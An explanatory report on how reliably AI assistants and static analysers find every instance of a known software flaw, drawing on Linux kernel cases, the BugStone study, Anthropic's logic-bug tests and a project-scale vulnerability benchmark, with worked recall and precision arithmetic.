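# How reliably AI assistants find every instance of a known software flaw

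## What it means to find every instance of a flaw

A mistake in one part of a large program often turns up in other parts. Security researchers call the search for further instances of a known flaw "variant analysis". People have long done this by hand, or with search tools that they had to program separately for each kind of flaw. Since at least 2024, they have also used AI assistants. It is fairly easy to show that an assistant has found some further instances, but much harder to show that it has found them all.

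### One unchecked return value

The Linux kernel, the operating system's central program, contains a macro (a named, reusable piece of code) called `create_singlethread_workqueue`. Drivers, the parts of the kernel that run particular devices, use it to set up a queue of jobs to run later. If there isn't enough memory for the queue, the macro returns NULL, a pointer to nothing. The driver should check for this, because trying to use a queue that doesn't exist can crash the system.

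In February 2016, a developer, Insu Yun, noticed that a driver for high-speed network cards left out the check, and added it. The fix covered only that driver, but Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, counted more than 197 other calls to the same macro across the kernel, some of them also unchecked. They found 16 separate fixes for this omission in the kernel's history, including one from February 2023, seven years after Yun's.

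A *flaw pattern* is a mistake described generally enough to recognise elsewhere. Here, the mistake is using the macro's result without checking that the call succeeded. Each place in the code where that happens is an *instance*, which the researchers call a *variant*. A *seed patch* is a fix used as the starting point of a search, in this case Yun's. Each of the other calls is only a *candidate* until a person or program has judged whether the check is missing.

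"Every instance" therefore depends on the wording of the pattern. A narrow wording covers one macro and about 200 calls, which a patient person could read in a few days. A slightly wider one, ignoring the failure of any function that allocates memory, covers far more calls, to functions whose names have nothing in common. A search can find every match for the pattern as written and still miss much of what the pattern's author was worried about. Trail of Bits' *Variant Analysis*, a set of instructions that the security firm publishes for the AI coding assistant Claude Code, lists an over-specific pattern among the reasons such searches fail, along with searching only the module where the first flaw was found.

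Developers do sometimes check every instance by hand. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, described how the kernel developer Al Viro went through all 160 places that use a particular data structure. Most were fine, but several had bugs. Viro commented that it would be nice to automate as much of this as possible.

### Why the same mistake recurs

Some functions are easy to misuse. Linux keeps a usage counter for each device so that it doesn't power down a device still in use, and the function `pm_runtime_get_sync` wakes a device and raises its counter. Functions of this type normally raise the counter only if they succeed, but this one raises it even when it fails. A caller that gets an error therefore still has to lower the counter, and many programmers did not know this or forgot. *One Simple API Can Cause Hundreds of Bugs* (He, Su and colleagues, 2023) traced more than ninety bugs to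 this function, according to Wu and colleagues, although the kernel calls it only a few hundred times.

Zhang (2020) gave the same diagnosis in *PM*, a patch to the kernel's power-management code, and added a replacement function that lowers the counter itself on failure. The kernel's developers accepted it. One of them, Geert Uytterhoeven, agreed that the old function was confusing, but said he had to read the new one's source code to be sure it was a safe substitute.

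In other cases, programmers may understand the function but forget the safeguard that goes with it. *Automatic Detection of Reference Counting Bugs in Linux Kernel Drivers* (Hattori, Kobayashi and Sakayori, 2026) describes a function that lets a device wake the computer from sleep. Whenever a driver fails or shuts down, it has to call a second function to turn this ability off, and many drivers lacked that call. Instead of repairing them one by one, Hattori and colleagues wrote a new function that turns it off automatically, and 31 drivers now use it.

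The way people maintain big programs makes this worse. Version 6.8 of the Linux kernel has 28 million lines, and each maintainer looks after one or a few modules and may never hear of a fix in someone else's. A user who reports a bug mostly wants that bug fixed. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks, has a similar limit. Of the 13 patches Wu and colleagues examined for four error-prone functions, four came from fuzzing, and each of those repaired only the failure the fuzzer had triggered.

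Flaws also spread between programs when developers copy code into other projects or fork a project (start a separately maintained copy), as *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes. Stone (2021) details one case in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. Apple and Microsoft both forked Adobe's font-handling code in the last century. In November 2014, Microsoft received a report that one operation in its version mishandled a negative number of arguments. Six years later, attackers were exploiting the same mistake in a different operation of Apple's version. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) compares public fixes across programming languages and finds the same classes of weakness even in unrelated code. For instance, command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run commands the attacker chooses,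 appears in both Python and Ruby.

### What a fix gives away

A fix to open-source software is public, so anyone can read which function was the problem and what check was missing, then look for places the fix did not touch. Wu and colleagues regard this as the most serious consequence of repairing instances one at a time. Defenders can run the same search as attackers, but they have to find every remaining instance because an attacker needs only one.

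Attackers do exploit flaws that resemble known ones. The evidence usually cited comes from Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone found that six of 24 zero-days caught in use during 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. Attackers could exploit some of them by changing only a line or two of earlier attack code. In the worst case, one group used the same method to exploit four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine while Microsoft issued fix after fix. One of those fixes failed to stop even the original attack.

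The share then rose. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants among 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 17 among 41, or 41%, for the whole year.

These figures count more than missed instances of a flaw, because Google uses "variant" more widely than "the same mistake in another place". At least two of the 17 were old flaws that returned when a later change undid the fix. In others, the first patch blocked the route the known attack took but left the underlying fault in place. Google asks that a patch be *correct*, meaning that it removes the flaw it addresses, and *comprehensive*, meaning that it covers every variant. The counts mix failures of both kinds, and only the second kind is a failure to find the other instances. One example of the second kind is a flaw in Google's own Pixel phones, which Stone lists as the same Linux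 bug in a different subsystem. The sample also includes only detected attacks, and Google concedes that part of the rise may come from defenders getting better at recognising variants.

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. If the share were still close to that of 2022, about three dozen of these would be flaws that defenders had already had a chance to fix.

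A newer figure covers published flaws whether or not anybody attacked them. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected security advisories about four classes of flaw in packages that run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. Of the advisories from January to July 2026, 45% (125 of 278) concerned a class of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. The share was 14% in 2025 and never above 10% in earlier years. The AI agent OpenClaw accounted for 50 of the 125, but the share is still 34% without it.

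Two flaws of the same class are not necessarily the same bug, so this is an upper estimate of the repeats that a good variant analysis could have caught. The jump may have come from AI-assisted audits finding old flaws or from AI-written code adding new ones, and Afonso and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. The two may both contribute, since the median repeat came 11 days after the previous advisory in AI agents and tools, but 2.8 years after it in other libraries.

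### The tools that do the searching

A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text, including code, to predict what comes next. It can answer questions about a piece of code, such as whether a call checks for failure. It can judge code that no one wrote a rule for, but it can also be wrong or give a different answer when asked the same question again.

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps. It chooses which files to open and which commands to run, reads the results, and decides what to do next. This lets it search a project much too big to read at once, but the model also decides which files not to open.

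*Static analysis* means using software to examine a program's code without running it. A static analyser that lists every direct call to a named function will produce the same list every time. But its results are only as good as its rules, which someone has to write. CodeQL, the tool that comes up most often in this field, takes these rules as queries.

In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Google's Big Sleep team argued that variant analysis suits language models better than an open-ended search for flaws. Variant analysis starts from a definite theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

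### Some, most and all

Suppose a program calls a function in 200 places, and 20 of those calls lack a necessary check. An assistant reports 24 calls as faulty and is right about 19 of them.

| | Check is missing | Call is fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Not reported | 1 | 175 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Recall* is the share of true instances that the search found (19 of 20, or 95%). *Precision* is the share of reports that were right (19 of 24, or 79%), and the *false discovery rate* is the share that were wrong (5 of 24, or 21%). Anyone can work out precision by reading the 24 reports, but working out recall requires knowing that there were 20 true instances, and nobody knows that total in a real project.

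In one real example, Hattori and colleagues used their static analysis tool, DrvHorn, to search 3,387 Linux drivers for mistakes in counters like the one described above. It flagged 777 drivers, and inspection by hand confirmed real bugs in 545, a precision of 70%. They call the other 29.9% a "false positive rate", but in most fields that term means the share of sound code that a search wrongly flags, which is 5 of 180 in the table. The tool also ran out of time on 807 drivers. The 545 confirmed cases, 424 of them previously unknown, are an impressive result, but they don't show what fraction of the bugs the tool caught.

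When people say that an assistant "finds variants" of a flaw, they may mean that it finds *some*, *most* or *all* of them. One confirmed instance is enough to prove that it finds some. The claim that it finds most is about recall, and checking it requires a list of true instances from another source. A single missed instance disproves the claim that it finds all, and no number of successes is enough to prove it. Published results mostly support the first claim and sometimes the second, but a defender who wants to be sure no instance remains needs the third.

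The distance between most and all is larger than it looks. Say that an assistant finds each of 20 instances with probability 0.95, and that each is a separate roll of the dice. The chance that it finds all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

An assistant with 95% recall misses at least one instance in nearly two searches out of three. If it finds each instance with 99% probability, the chance of a complete search is about 82%. A 90% chance would require about 99.5% per instance. The chance of a complete search falls as the number of instances grows. The last column below uses 90 instances, roughly the number of bugs traced to `pm_runtime_get_sync`.

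| Chance of finding each instance | All of 5 found | All of 20 found | All of 90 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 40% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 91% |

### When misses cluster

An assistant that misses one instance of a flaw is more likely to miss others, because the misses have a common cause. If it never opens a certain directory, it misses every instance there. If it searches for a function by name, it misses every place where programmers call that function through a wrapper, a second function that does little except call the first.

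This can raise the chance of a complete search. Suppose the 20 instances are spread evenly across four modules, and the assistant has a 95% chance of finding all five instances in a module and otherwise finds none of them. Each instance still has a 95% chance of being found, and the assistant still misses one per search on average. But the chance of finding all 20 is now 0.95^4, or about 81%, compared with 36% if the assistant found each instance independently. However, a failed search now misses at least five instances, whereas with independent discovery it would usually miss one or two.

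Misses can also cluster on the same instance. If the assistant finds 19 plain instances in every search but always misses a twentieth because it sits behind a wrapper the assistant never recognises, recall is 95% every time and the chance of finding everything is zero. An average recall of 95% over 20 instances is thus compatible with any chance of finding everything from 0 to 95%. Working out the actual chance requires looking at which instances the assistant misses as well as how many.

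Whether misses are independent matters most when deciding whether to search again. If each search independently has a 5% chance of missing any given instance, the chance that two searches both miss it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance that together they find all 20 rises from 36% to 95%. But if the assistant has a blind spot, the second search will miss the same instances as the first, which raises confidence in the result without making it more complete.

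Using a different model for the second search should help, though probably less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Multiple-choice questions are very different from code search, and the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Still, it suggests that a second vendor's model may share many of the first model's blind spots, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure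 Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues that bears more directly on reliability. Combining models made their failures less correlated, but the gain in reliability was less than half of what independence would predict, and it depended far more on the choice of models than on the prompts.

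## Searching from one fixed bug by stating the rule and judging each place

BugStone, a system that Wu and colleagues at IBM Research and the university William & Mary published in October 2025, uses an ordinary program to list every place that uses the function in question. The model doesn't choose which code to look at, and only answers one yes-or-no question about each place on the list. If BugStone misses an instance, either the program didn't list the place or the model judged it to be fine.

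### From one patch to 197 questions

BugStone starts with a seed patch. A patch contains the changed lines, a few lines on either side, and a message that may include email headers, timestamps and links as well as a description of the problem. BugStone keeps only the description from the message and replaces the few surrounding lines with the whole function. It needs the extra code because the cause of a bug can be dozens of lines from the fix. For example, a function may reserve memory near its start and fail to release it in error-handling code near its end.

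A language model then condenses the seed patch into a "security coding rule", a sentence on how to use the function correctly. It turned Insu Yun's 2016 fix into the rule that code must check the result of `create_singlethread_workqueue` before using it. The model's instructions include three template sentences to fill in where they fit, and require it to rely only on evidence in the patch and keep the function names that appear there.

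Next, a static analyser finds every call to the macro and copies the function containing it. For the workqueue macro, it found 197 calls. The model receives the rule and one function at a time, works through the code line by line, and answers YES if there must be a violation and NO otherwise. It answered YES for 10 of the 197. People reviewed those 10 and found four true violations, three of which were bugs like the one Yun had fixed.

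Most of the reports were therefore wrong, but reading ten functions is far less work than reading 197. This example does not show how many of the other 187 calls also lacked the check.

The rule also determines which places get listed. Wu and colleagues later searched the whole kernel with 135 rules. Of these, 54 repeat the same sentence about checking a result, each with a different function name, and another 57 share one sentence about cleaning up after a failure. The 54 rules come close to covering the wider flaw pattern of ignoring a failed call, but only for the functions they name. BugStone doesn't list places where a programmer makes the same mistake with another function. It presumably also misses calls that pass through a wrapper, unless someone writes a rule for the wrapper.

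If the rule is too abstract, the model reports too much, and if it is too detailed, the model recognises only near-copies of the original bug. Wu and colleagues settled on rules that name the function, the required handling, the damage if a programmer forgets it, and any limits on where the rule applies. These rules are in ordinary English, so the model has to interpret them again at every place. *TyPatch* (2026), a later system for the Linux kernel, instead converts patches into typestate rules, which formally specify the order in which code may perform operations on an object.

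### The effect of how the flaw is described

To test the model's judgement, Wu and colleagues needed bugs with known answers. They took 23 papers on finding kernel bugs from leading security conferences and collected the 1,910 patches that the researchers behind them had contributed to Linux. Of these, 850 belonged to 80 patterns with at least two patches each. Another 39 each fixed a misuse that occurred only once in the collection.

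They excluded the remaining 1,021 patches, more than half of the total. Some changed what the code was supposed to do, so they have little to do with recurring flaws. Others fixed timing conflicts between parts of a program, or bugs that a reader can understand only by following the code through several functions. The results below don't cover these harder bugs.

One patch from each of the 80 patterns served as the seed, which left 770 patches for the test. Each test patch supplied two code snippets, the function before the fix (buggy) and after it (sound). The model judged the 1,540 snippets separately.

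Besides recall and precision, Wu and colleagues measured *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model calls the unpatched version buggy and the patched version sound. Tossing a coin for each snippet would get both right in 25% of pairs. A model that answered YES to everything would have perfect recall and 50% precision, but a pairwise accuracy of zero.

They tried six models with several kinds of description. The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 4, which they chose for the later kernel search because it was cheap, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which was the most accurate.

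| What the model received with the code | Llama 4: recall | Precision | Pairwise accuracy | o4-mini: recall | Precision | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.4% | 53.5% | 17.3% | 85.1% | 61.3% | 37.3% |
| Seed patch | 72.5% | 88.0% | 63.9% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 77.8% |
| Rule written by an expert | 81.4% | 88.8% | 72.8% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| Rule generated from the patch | 85.8% | 92.2% | 79.1% | 92.9% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
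| Generated rule and seed patch | 83.1% | 91.8% | 77.0% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 84.1% |

With no description of the flaw, Llama 4 still caught 83% of the buggy snippets, almost as many as with the generated rule. But it called both versions buggy in 66% of pairs (recall minus pairwise accuracy), which is why it scored worse than random guessing. With the generated rule, that share fell to about 7%, so the rule helped Llama 4 mainly by reducing false alarms on sound code.

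The seed patch alone helped less than a rule, and it lowered Llama 4's recall by 11 points compared with no description at all. Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of raw patches to their uneven quality and to the other code in them, which can distract the model. A patch shows only one example of the flaw, so the model has to guess which features are essential. A patch also makes each question more than twice as long, and so more expensive.

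More surprisingly, generated rules beat the ones experts wrote. Wu and colleagues think this is because experts word their rules differently and may accidentally add or leave out a condition. That may be right, but the generated rules also had an advantage because the researchers designed the templates after studying the same collection of patches used for the test. Two of the three templates in the model's instructions fit 634 of the 770 cases. A flaw that fits no template might get a worse rule. The smallest Llama model did better with the experts' rules, perhaps because those rules read more like ordinary language.

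Small changes in the instructions can also have large effects. When Wu and colleagues removed the sentence telling the model to analyse the code line by line, Llama 3.3 70B began answering NO to almost everything. Its recall fell from 78% to 7%, while its precision rose from 91% to 95%. Anyone who checked only the flaws it reported would have thought the search had improved. The same change barely affected Llama 4 and o4-mini.

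All six models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably score higher. The tested models also differed a lot in completeness. Llama 4 missed about 109 of the 770 buggy snippets, and o4-mini missed about 55. Each pattern had almost ten test cases on average. If misses were independent, Llama 4 would find all ten instances of a flaw about 22% of the time, and o4-mini about 48%.

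These recall figures also measure only the model's judgement. The researchers gave it the right functions, already extracted from the kernel, so the figures don't account for instances that the static analyser would have failed to list.

### Why the model missed instances it was looking at

Wu and colleagues went through Llama 4's wrong answers by hand. Most of the misses happened because the model didn't cover every case in the code, especially when the code was long. A function may have five error paths, four of which release the memory correctly, and the model has to check all five to notice the one that doesn't. It often failed to do this even when told to reason step by step. The researchers add that a model may return an incomplete list even when asked only to list all the functions or variables in a file.

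BugStone was meant to avoid this problem by having a static analyser do the listing, but the analyser lists only the calls. The model still has to list the error paths inside each function. A natural improvement would be to have a program list the paths too and ask the model about each one separately, though this would cost more.

The results for different kinds of rule fit this explanation fairly well. For rules about checking a function's result, recall was 88% and precision 97%. Both were lower, at 83% and 91%, for rules about releasing something on every later error path, which require more tracing through the code. Still, 88% recall is not very high for noticing whether a check is there.

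Some misses came from conditions that depend on each other. If a function reserves memory only in certain circumstances, it should release the memory only in those circumstances, and the model often failed to account for this. In a few cases it made up what a function does and concluded that the rule didn't apply. In a few others, the answer depended on code in another function that the snippet didn't include.

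The false alarms had similar causes. Sometimes the model got the order of events wrong and reported that an error path failed to release memory, although that path ran before the program had reserved any. In other cases it confused functions with similar names. When the rule was to check the result of `clk_prepare`, it also commented on `clk_prepare_enable`. Wu and colleagues treat this as a hallucination that a simple filter could remove. But someone who named one function only as an example of a wider pattern might want to know about the other, and a filter that enforces the narrow wording would delete that report.

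### The search of the Linux kernel

For the full search, Wu and colleagues used 119 rules from the patches they had read, including those for the 39 one-off misuses. They added 16 more by having a small model summarise 1.06 million kernel patches, grouping similar summaries, and checking the 200 largest groups by hand. The static analyser found 148,664 candidates for the 135 rules. Llama 4 judged each once and flagged 22,568, or 15%.

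The researchers read a random sample of 400 flagged candidates and confirmed 246 as true violations, a precision of 61.5%. Allowing for sampling error, the precision across all the reports was probably between 57% and 66%. That would mean about 13,900 true violations, a large number for one automated pass over a program that many other tools had already examined.

Not all of these are security flaws, or even bugs. Of the 246, 22 could make the kernel use an invalid pointer and 80 could leak memory or other resources. Another 85 were type errors, such as storing a large number in a variable that is too small for it, and the rest included issues such as slow code. Some violations are harmless. In one driver, a function failed to release memory after an error, but its callers released it instead. Developers had also deliberately left error handling out of some code that runs at system startup.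 They told the researchers that a failure there is unlikely and that the module would exit.

BugStone searches for violations of a rule, but a violation is only a bug if nothing elsewhere compensates for it. The model is given one function at a time, so it can't check whether anything does. This limit can also hide real bugs, for example when a function passes an unchecked pointer back to its caller, where the crash happens.

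### Why precision falls when instances are rare

Llama 4's precision was 92% in the test and about 62% in the kernel, but it may have judged the kernel's code just as well. Exactly half of the test snippets were buggy, while most uses of a function in a real program are fine, so there are many more chances to raise a false alarm and fewer bugs to find.

In the test, Llama 4 flagged 85.8% of the buggy snippets, and its precision of 92.2% implies that it also flagged about 7.3% of the sound ones. The following table applies these two rates to 1,000 imaginary places in a program.

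| True instances among 1,000 places | Instances flagged | Sound places flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 429 | 36 | 92% |
| 100 | 86 | 65 | 57% |
| 20 | 17 | 71 | 19% |

The model is equally good in every row, and its recall is always about 86%. Only the number of instances changes. In general, if *p* is the share of places that are true instances, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of sound places that the model flags, then

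precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator takes over.

The rarity of true violations in the kernel could account for the whole drop in precision. If Llama 4 made errors at the same rates there as in the test, and about 10% of candidates were true violations, it would have flagged 15% of candidates with a precision of 57%, close to the 61.5% that Wu and colleagues found.

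The workqueue macro is a more extreme case, with four known violations among 197 calls. At a false alarm rate of 7.3%, the model would have raised about 14 false alarms. It raised six, but its precision was still only 40%.

As developers fix more instances of a flaw, the remaining ones become rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of the model's new reports even if the model is as accurate as before. Someone who reads 50 wrong reports in a row may conclude that no instances are left, but they would see much the same if one or two remained.

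### The 126,096 places that nobody checked

Llama 4 answered NO for 126,096 of the kernel candidates. Wu and colleagues don't report checking any of these answers, so Llama 4's recall in the kernel is unknown.

The search missed about 2,300 violations if its recall was 86%, as in the test, or about 9,300 if its recall was 60%. Everything the researchers observed is compatible with either figure. Reading a random sample of the rejected candidates would have narrowed the range.

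Recall may be lower in the kernel than in the test, because the test consisted of bugs that earlier researchers had already found and repaired, mostly with automated tools. The bugs that remain in the kernel are those that the tools and the kernel's developers missed. Some of the things that made these bugs hard to find, such as long functions and tangled conditions, also make them hard for a language model to find.

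Efforts to improve precision may make this worse. Wu and colleagues hope to cut false alarms by questioning the model several times and by comparing different models' answers. If a report counts only when several answers agree, there will be fewer false alarms but also more misses. A defender who wants every instance should instead keep any place that at least one run flags, which means reading more wrong reports. The researchers had reason to prefer fewer false alarms, because they already had far more reports than they could read and worried about overwhelming the kernel's maintainers.

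### Twenty-one logic bugs

A more recent test used much stronger models and gave them a more demanding task. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) is about bugs in which a program breaks an *invariant*, an implicit rule about how it should work. For example, compressing a file and then unpacking it should return the same file. A program that breaks an invariant often gives a wrong answer without crashing, so tools that watch for crashes miss the bug.

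*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the test used 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, a database, eight were in image-png, which handles PNG images, and four were in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix, without the patch. In the "blind" trials it had to work out the invariant itself, and in the "informed" trials they told it the invariant.

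Two of the four methods compared worked well. In *agentic code review*, the model searches the code for flaws and decides for itself where to look. This found 11 of the 21 bugs blind and 20 when informed. In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to show by argument that the code always obeys the invariant, and a step that fails may point to a bug. This found 8 bugs blind and all 21 when informed.

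The methods that relied on more tooling did badly. Fuzzing with the model's help found no bugs in the blind trials and one in the informed trials. Symbolic execution, which analyses code using symbols in place of actual inputs to work out which inputs reach which parts of the code, also found none in the blind trials. In the informed trials, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code for this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

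The grading was stricter than in the BugStone test. The model had to submit an input that triggered the bug, and a grader ran it on the versions from before and after the fix. The bug counted as found if the results differed. Pogorelec notes that the researchers assumed a successful input meant the model had understood the bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and scoring came only at the end, so an input could occasionally have succeeded by luck. However, fuzzing failed almost completely, which suggests that luck was seldom enough.

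The different grading helps explain why a hint stating the rule raised Llama 4's recall by only two points but nearly doubled the number of bugs that Mythos 5 found by code review. Llama 4 could score well on recall by calling everything buggy, while Mythos 5 got credit only if it identified the flaw precisely enough to trigger it.

Working out the rule from the code alone is hard, partly because the code doesn't always contain it. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an earlier agent that inferred such rules from function names, comments and documentation, then tested whether the code followed them. The researchers checked 50 of its reports and found that 56% were valid bugs. They also told the maintainers of a date library that its Easter function sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers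 replied that this was intended, since the function also covers the older Julian calendar. Starting from a fixed bug helps because the fix is evidence of what the developers want the code to do.

Even so, the informed trials were probably easier than a real search for variants, because the researchers supplied the invariant that the target bug violated. A defender knows only the invariant that an earlier bug violated, and the next bug may violate a slightly different one.

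Llama 4 missed so many bugs mainly because it failed to cover every case, which an informal proof that code is correct has to do. Once Mythos 5 knew what to prove, it missed no bugs with this method. But the method found only one more bug than code review, which is at most a hint that it is more thorough. No program checked the arguments, so the model could still have skipped a case without anyone noticing.

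All these scores pool three runs per bug and count a bug as found if any run found it. Code review found 11 bugs blind, or 52% of the total, but the average single run could have found anywhere from 17% of the bugs, if only one run found each of the 11, to 52%, if all three runs did. The pooled score is a fair measure for a defender who runs a search three times and combines the results, but it overstates what to expect from one search.

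The researchers also checked for memorisation, since all the bugs were public and might have been described in the models' training data. They asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. If a model can describe a bug from memory, finding that bug proves little about its ability to read code. But even a model that fails this test could still have been trained on the corrected code, which might help it spot the faulty version.

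Models have improved quickly. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) found 15. The BugStone results are therefore probably a poor guide to how often a current model would misjudge a function, but their lessons about rare instances and unchecked rejections don't depend on the model.

### One target at a time

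Each case in Anthropic's test had one target bug, and the model succeeded if it found that bug. The score doesn't show whether the model would have gone on to find more violations of the same invariant. BugStone's test included many instances of each pattern, but the model saw them one at a time, so it never had to decide when to stop looking. To measure whether a search is complete, researchers would need to test the model on a whole program that contains several known instances of one pattern and count how often it finds them all.

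A method that misses 13% of bugs would still find all 21 about one time in twenty, so the perfect score can't quite rule out a miss rate that high. At that rate, and if misses are independent, the chance of finding all of 20 instances would be only about 6%. The true rate may well be much lower, but 21 bugs from four programs are too few to show it.

The same runs also found 316 bugs that were not targets, according to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026). Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. The programs thus contained at least 15 times as many bugs as the 21 targets picked out beforehand, and the score covers only those targets.

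Anthropic also used informal proofs on the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Faisal reports that Anthropic found more than 100 soundness bugs. These all break one general rule, that the verifier must never accept an unsafe program, so this was much closer to a search for every instance of a flaw. But its recall is unknown because nobody has a list of all the verifier's soundness bugs.

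## Letting an AI agent search a whole project

In BugStone, a program lists the places to check and the model judges them one at a time. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex does both jobs. It receives a repository (all of a project's source files) and a request such as "find the memory leaks", then chooses which code to read and when to stop.

### How an agent moves through the code

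An agent usually begins with a text search. To look for memory leaks in a C program, it might search for `malloc`, the standard function for reserving memory, using `grep`, a command that prints every line containing a given piece of text. It opens some of the matching files, reads the code around each match, and perhaps follows a call into another function. It then picks new words to search for based on what it read. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this as a loop, in which the result of each step informs the model's next decision.

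Claude Code searches the current files directly and keeps no index of them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases*, this avoids stale results, such as a function that the team renamed two weeks ago. But the search works best when the model already has enough context to know where to look.

`grep` finds every line that matches a search term, but the agent has to think of the right term. The matching lines also don't show how the code fits together, such as which functions call which. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex on a standard set of bug reports. Codex's first guess at the faulty file was right 91% of the time, but its five best guesses at the faulty functions included all of them in only 83% of cases. It sometimes stopped at the line that calls a function without opening the function itself. *RepoNav*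 (2026) describes the same gap between reaching the right file and identifying the right function.

A tool that shows which functions call which should help, but in a pilot on 20 tasks the agent seldom used one and mostly kept to `grep`. Lin and colleagues then wrote the same information into the source files as comments, so that it turned up in ordinary text searches. The agent followed more of the links between functions, and its results varied about half as much from run to run. Without such help, two runs on the same task may visit different files, because a small difference in an early search changes the searches that follow.

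Nothing in this loop measures how much of the project the agent has covered, so the agent can easily treat a partial search as a complete one. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, a search tool returned at most five results, a limit stated in its documentation. When five calendar events came back, the model treated them as the complete list. An agent searching code can easily make the same mistake when the tool cuts off a long list of matches.

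### A test on 265 known vulnerabilities

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how many known vulnerabilities such a search finds. They ran eleven tools on complete projects containing 265 vulnerabilities of eight types, taken from three published datasets. Of these, 110 were in C or C++ projects and 155 were in Java projects.

Two of the tools were general agents: Codex with the model GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five were research systems that use a language model inside a fixed procedure: RepoAudit, KNighter, IRIS, LLMDFA and INFERROI. The other four were conventional static analysers: CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer. Most tools handle only some of the eight types.

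A tool got credit for a vulnerability if it reported the correct location. A report counted as false if it involved a file with a known vulnerability but didn't match that vulnerability. A genuine but unlisted bug in such a file therefore counted against the tool, so the precision figures are probably too low.

The table shows recall on C and C++ code. A memory leak occurs when a program fails to release memory, and a use-after-free bug occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. RepoAudit and KNighter ran with GPT-5.4.

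| Type of flaw | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL | RepoAudit | KNighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | 50 | 68% | 80% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Use after free | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use of a null pointer | 35 | 63% | 46% | 34% | 6% | 0% |
| All | 110 | 60% | 59% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

Most of the Java flaws involve untrusted input. In path traversal, an attacker gets the program to open files outside the folder it should use, and in cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view. The last column shows the best specialised tool for each type, again with GPT-5.4.

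| Type of flaw | Cases | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL | Best specialised tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 49 | 76% | 90% | 33% | IRIS, 47% |
| Command injection | 11 | 18% | 45% | 0% | IRIS, 9% |
| Cross-site scripting | 28 | 50% | 64% | 4% | IRIS, 18% |
| Code injection | 17 | 41% | 88% | 0% | IRIS, 24% |
| Resource left open | 50 | 78% | 90% | 10% | INFERROI, 66% |
| All | 155 | 64% | 82% | 14% | – |

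Claude Code beat all nine other kinds of tool on every type of flaw, often by a wide margin. Codex did too, except on command injection, where it and SpotBugs each found two of the 11 cases. Claude Code found more of the Java flaws than Codex, but it also made 382 reports to Codex's 192. A third of Claude Code's reports matched a known vulnerability, compared with half of Codex's.

The other tools scored low partly because of how Li and colleagues set them up. KNighter writes a checker from an existing bug fix. They gave it the 18 fixes from its original study, which evidently weren't similar enough to these 110 vulnerabilities. They ran CodeQL with 48 ready-made queries, none written for the project being searched.

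A stronger model did little to raise the specialised tools' recall. Switching IRIS from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 reduced its false reports, but also reduced the number of vulnerabilities it found from 43 to 33 of its 105 targets. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found two of the C and C++ vulnerabilities, while Codex found 66.

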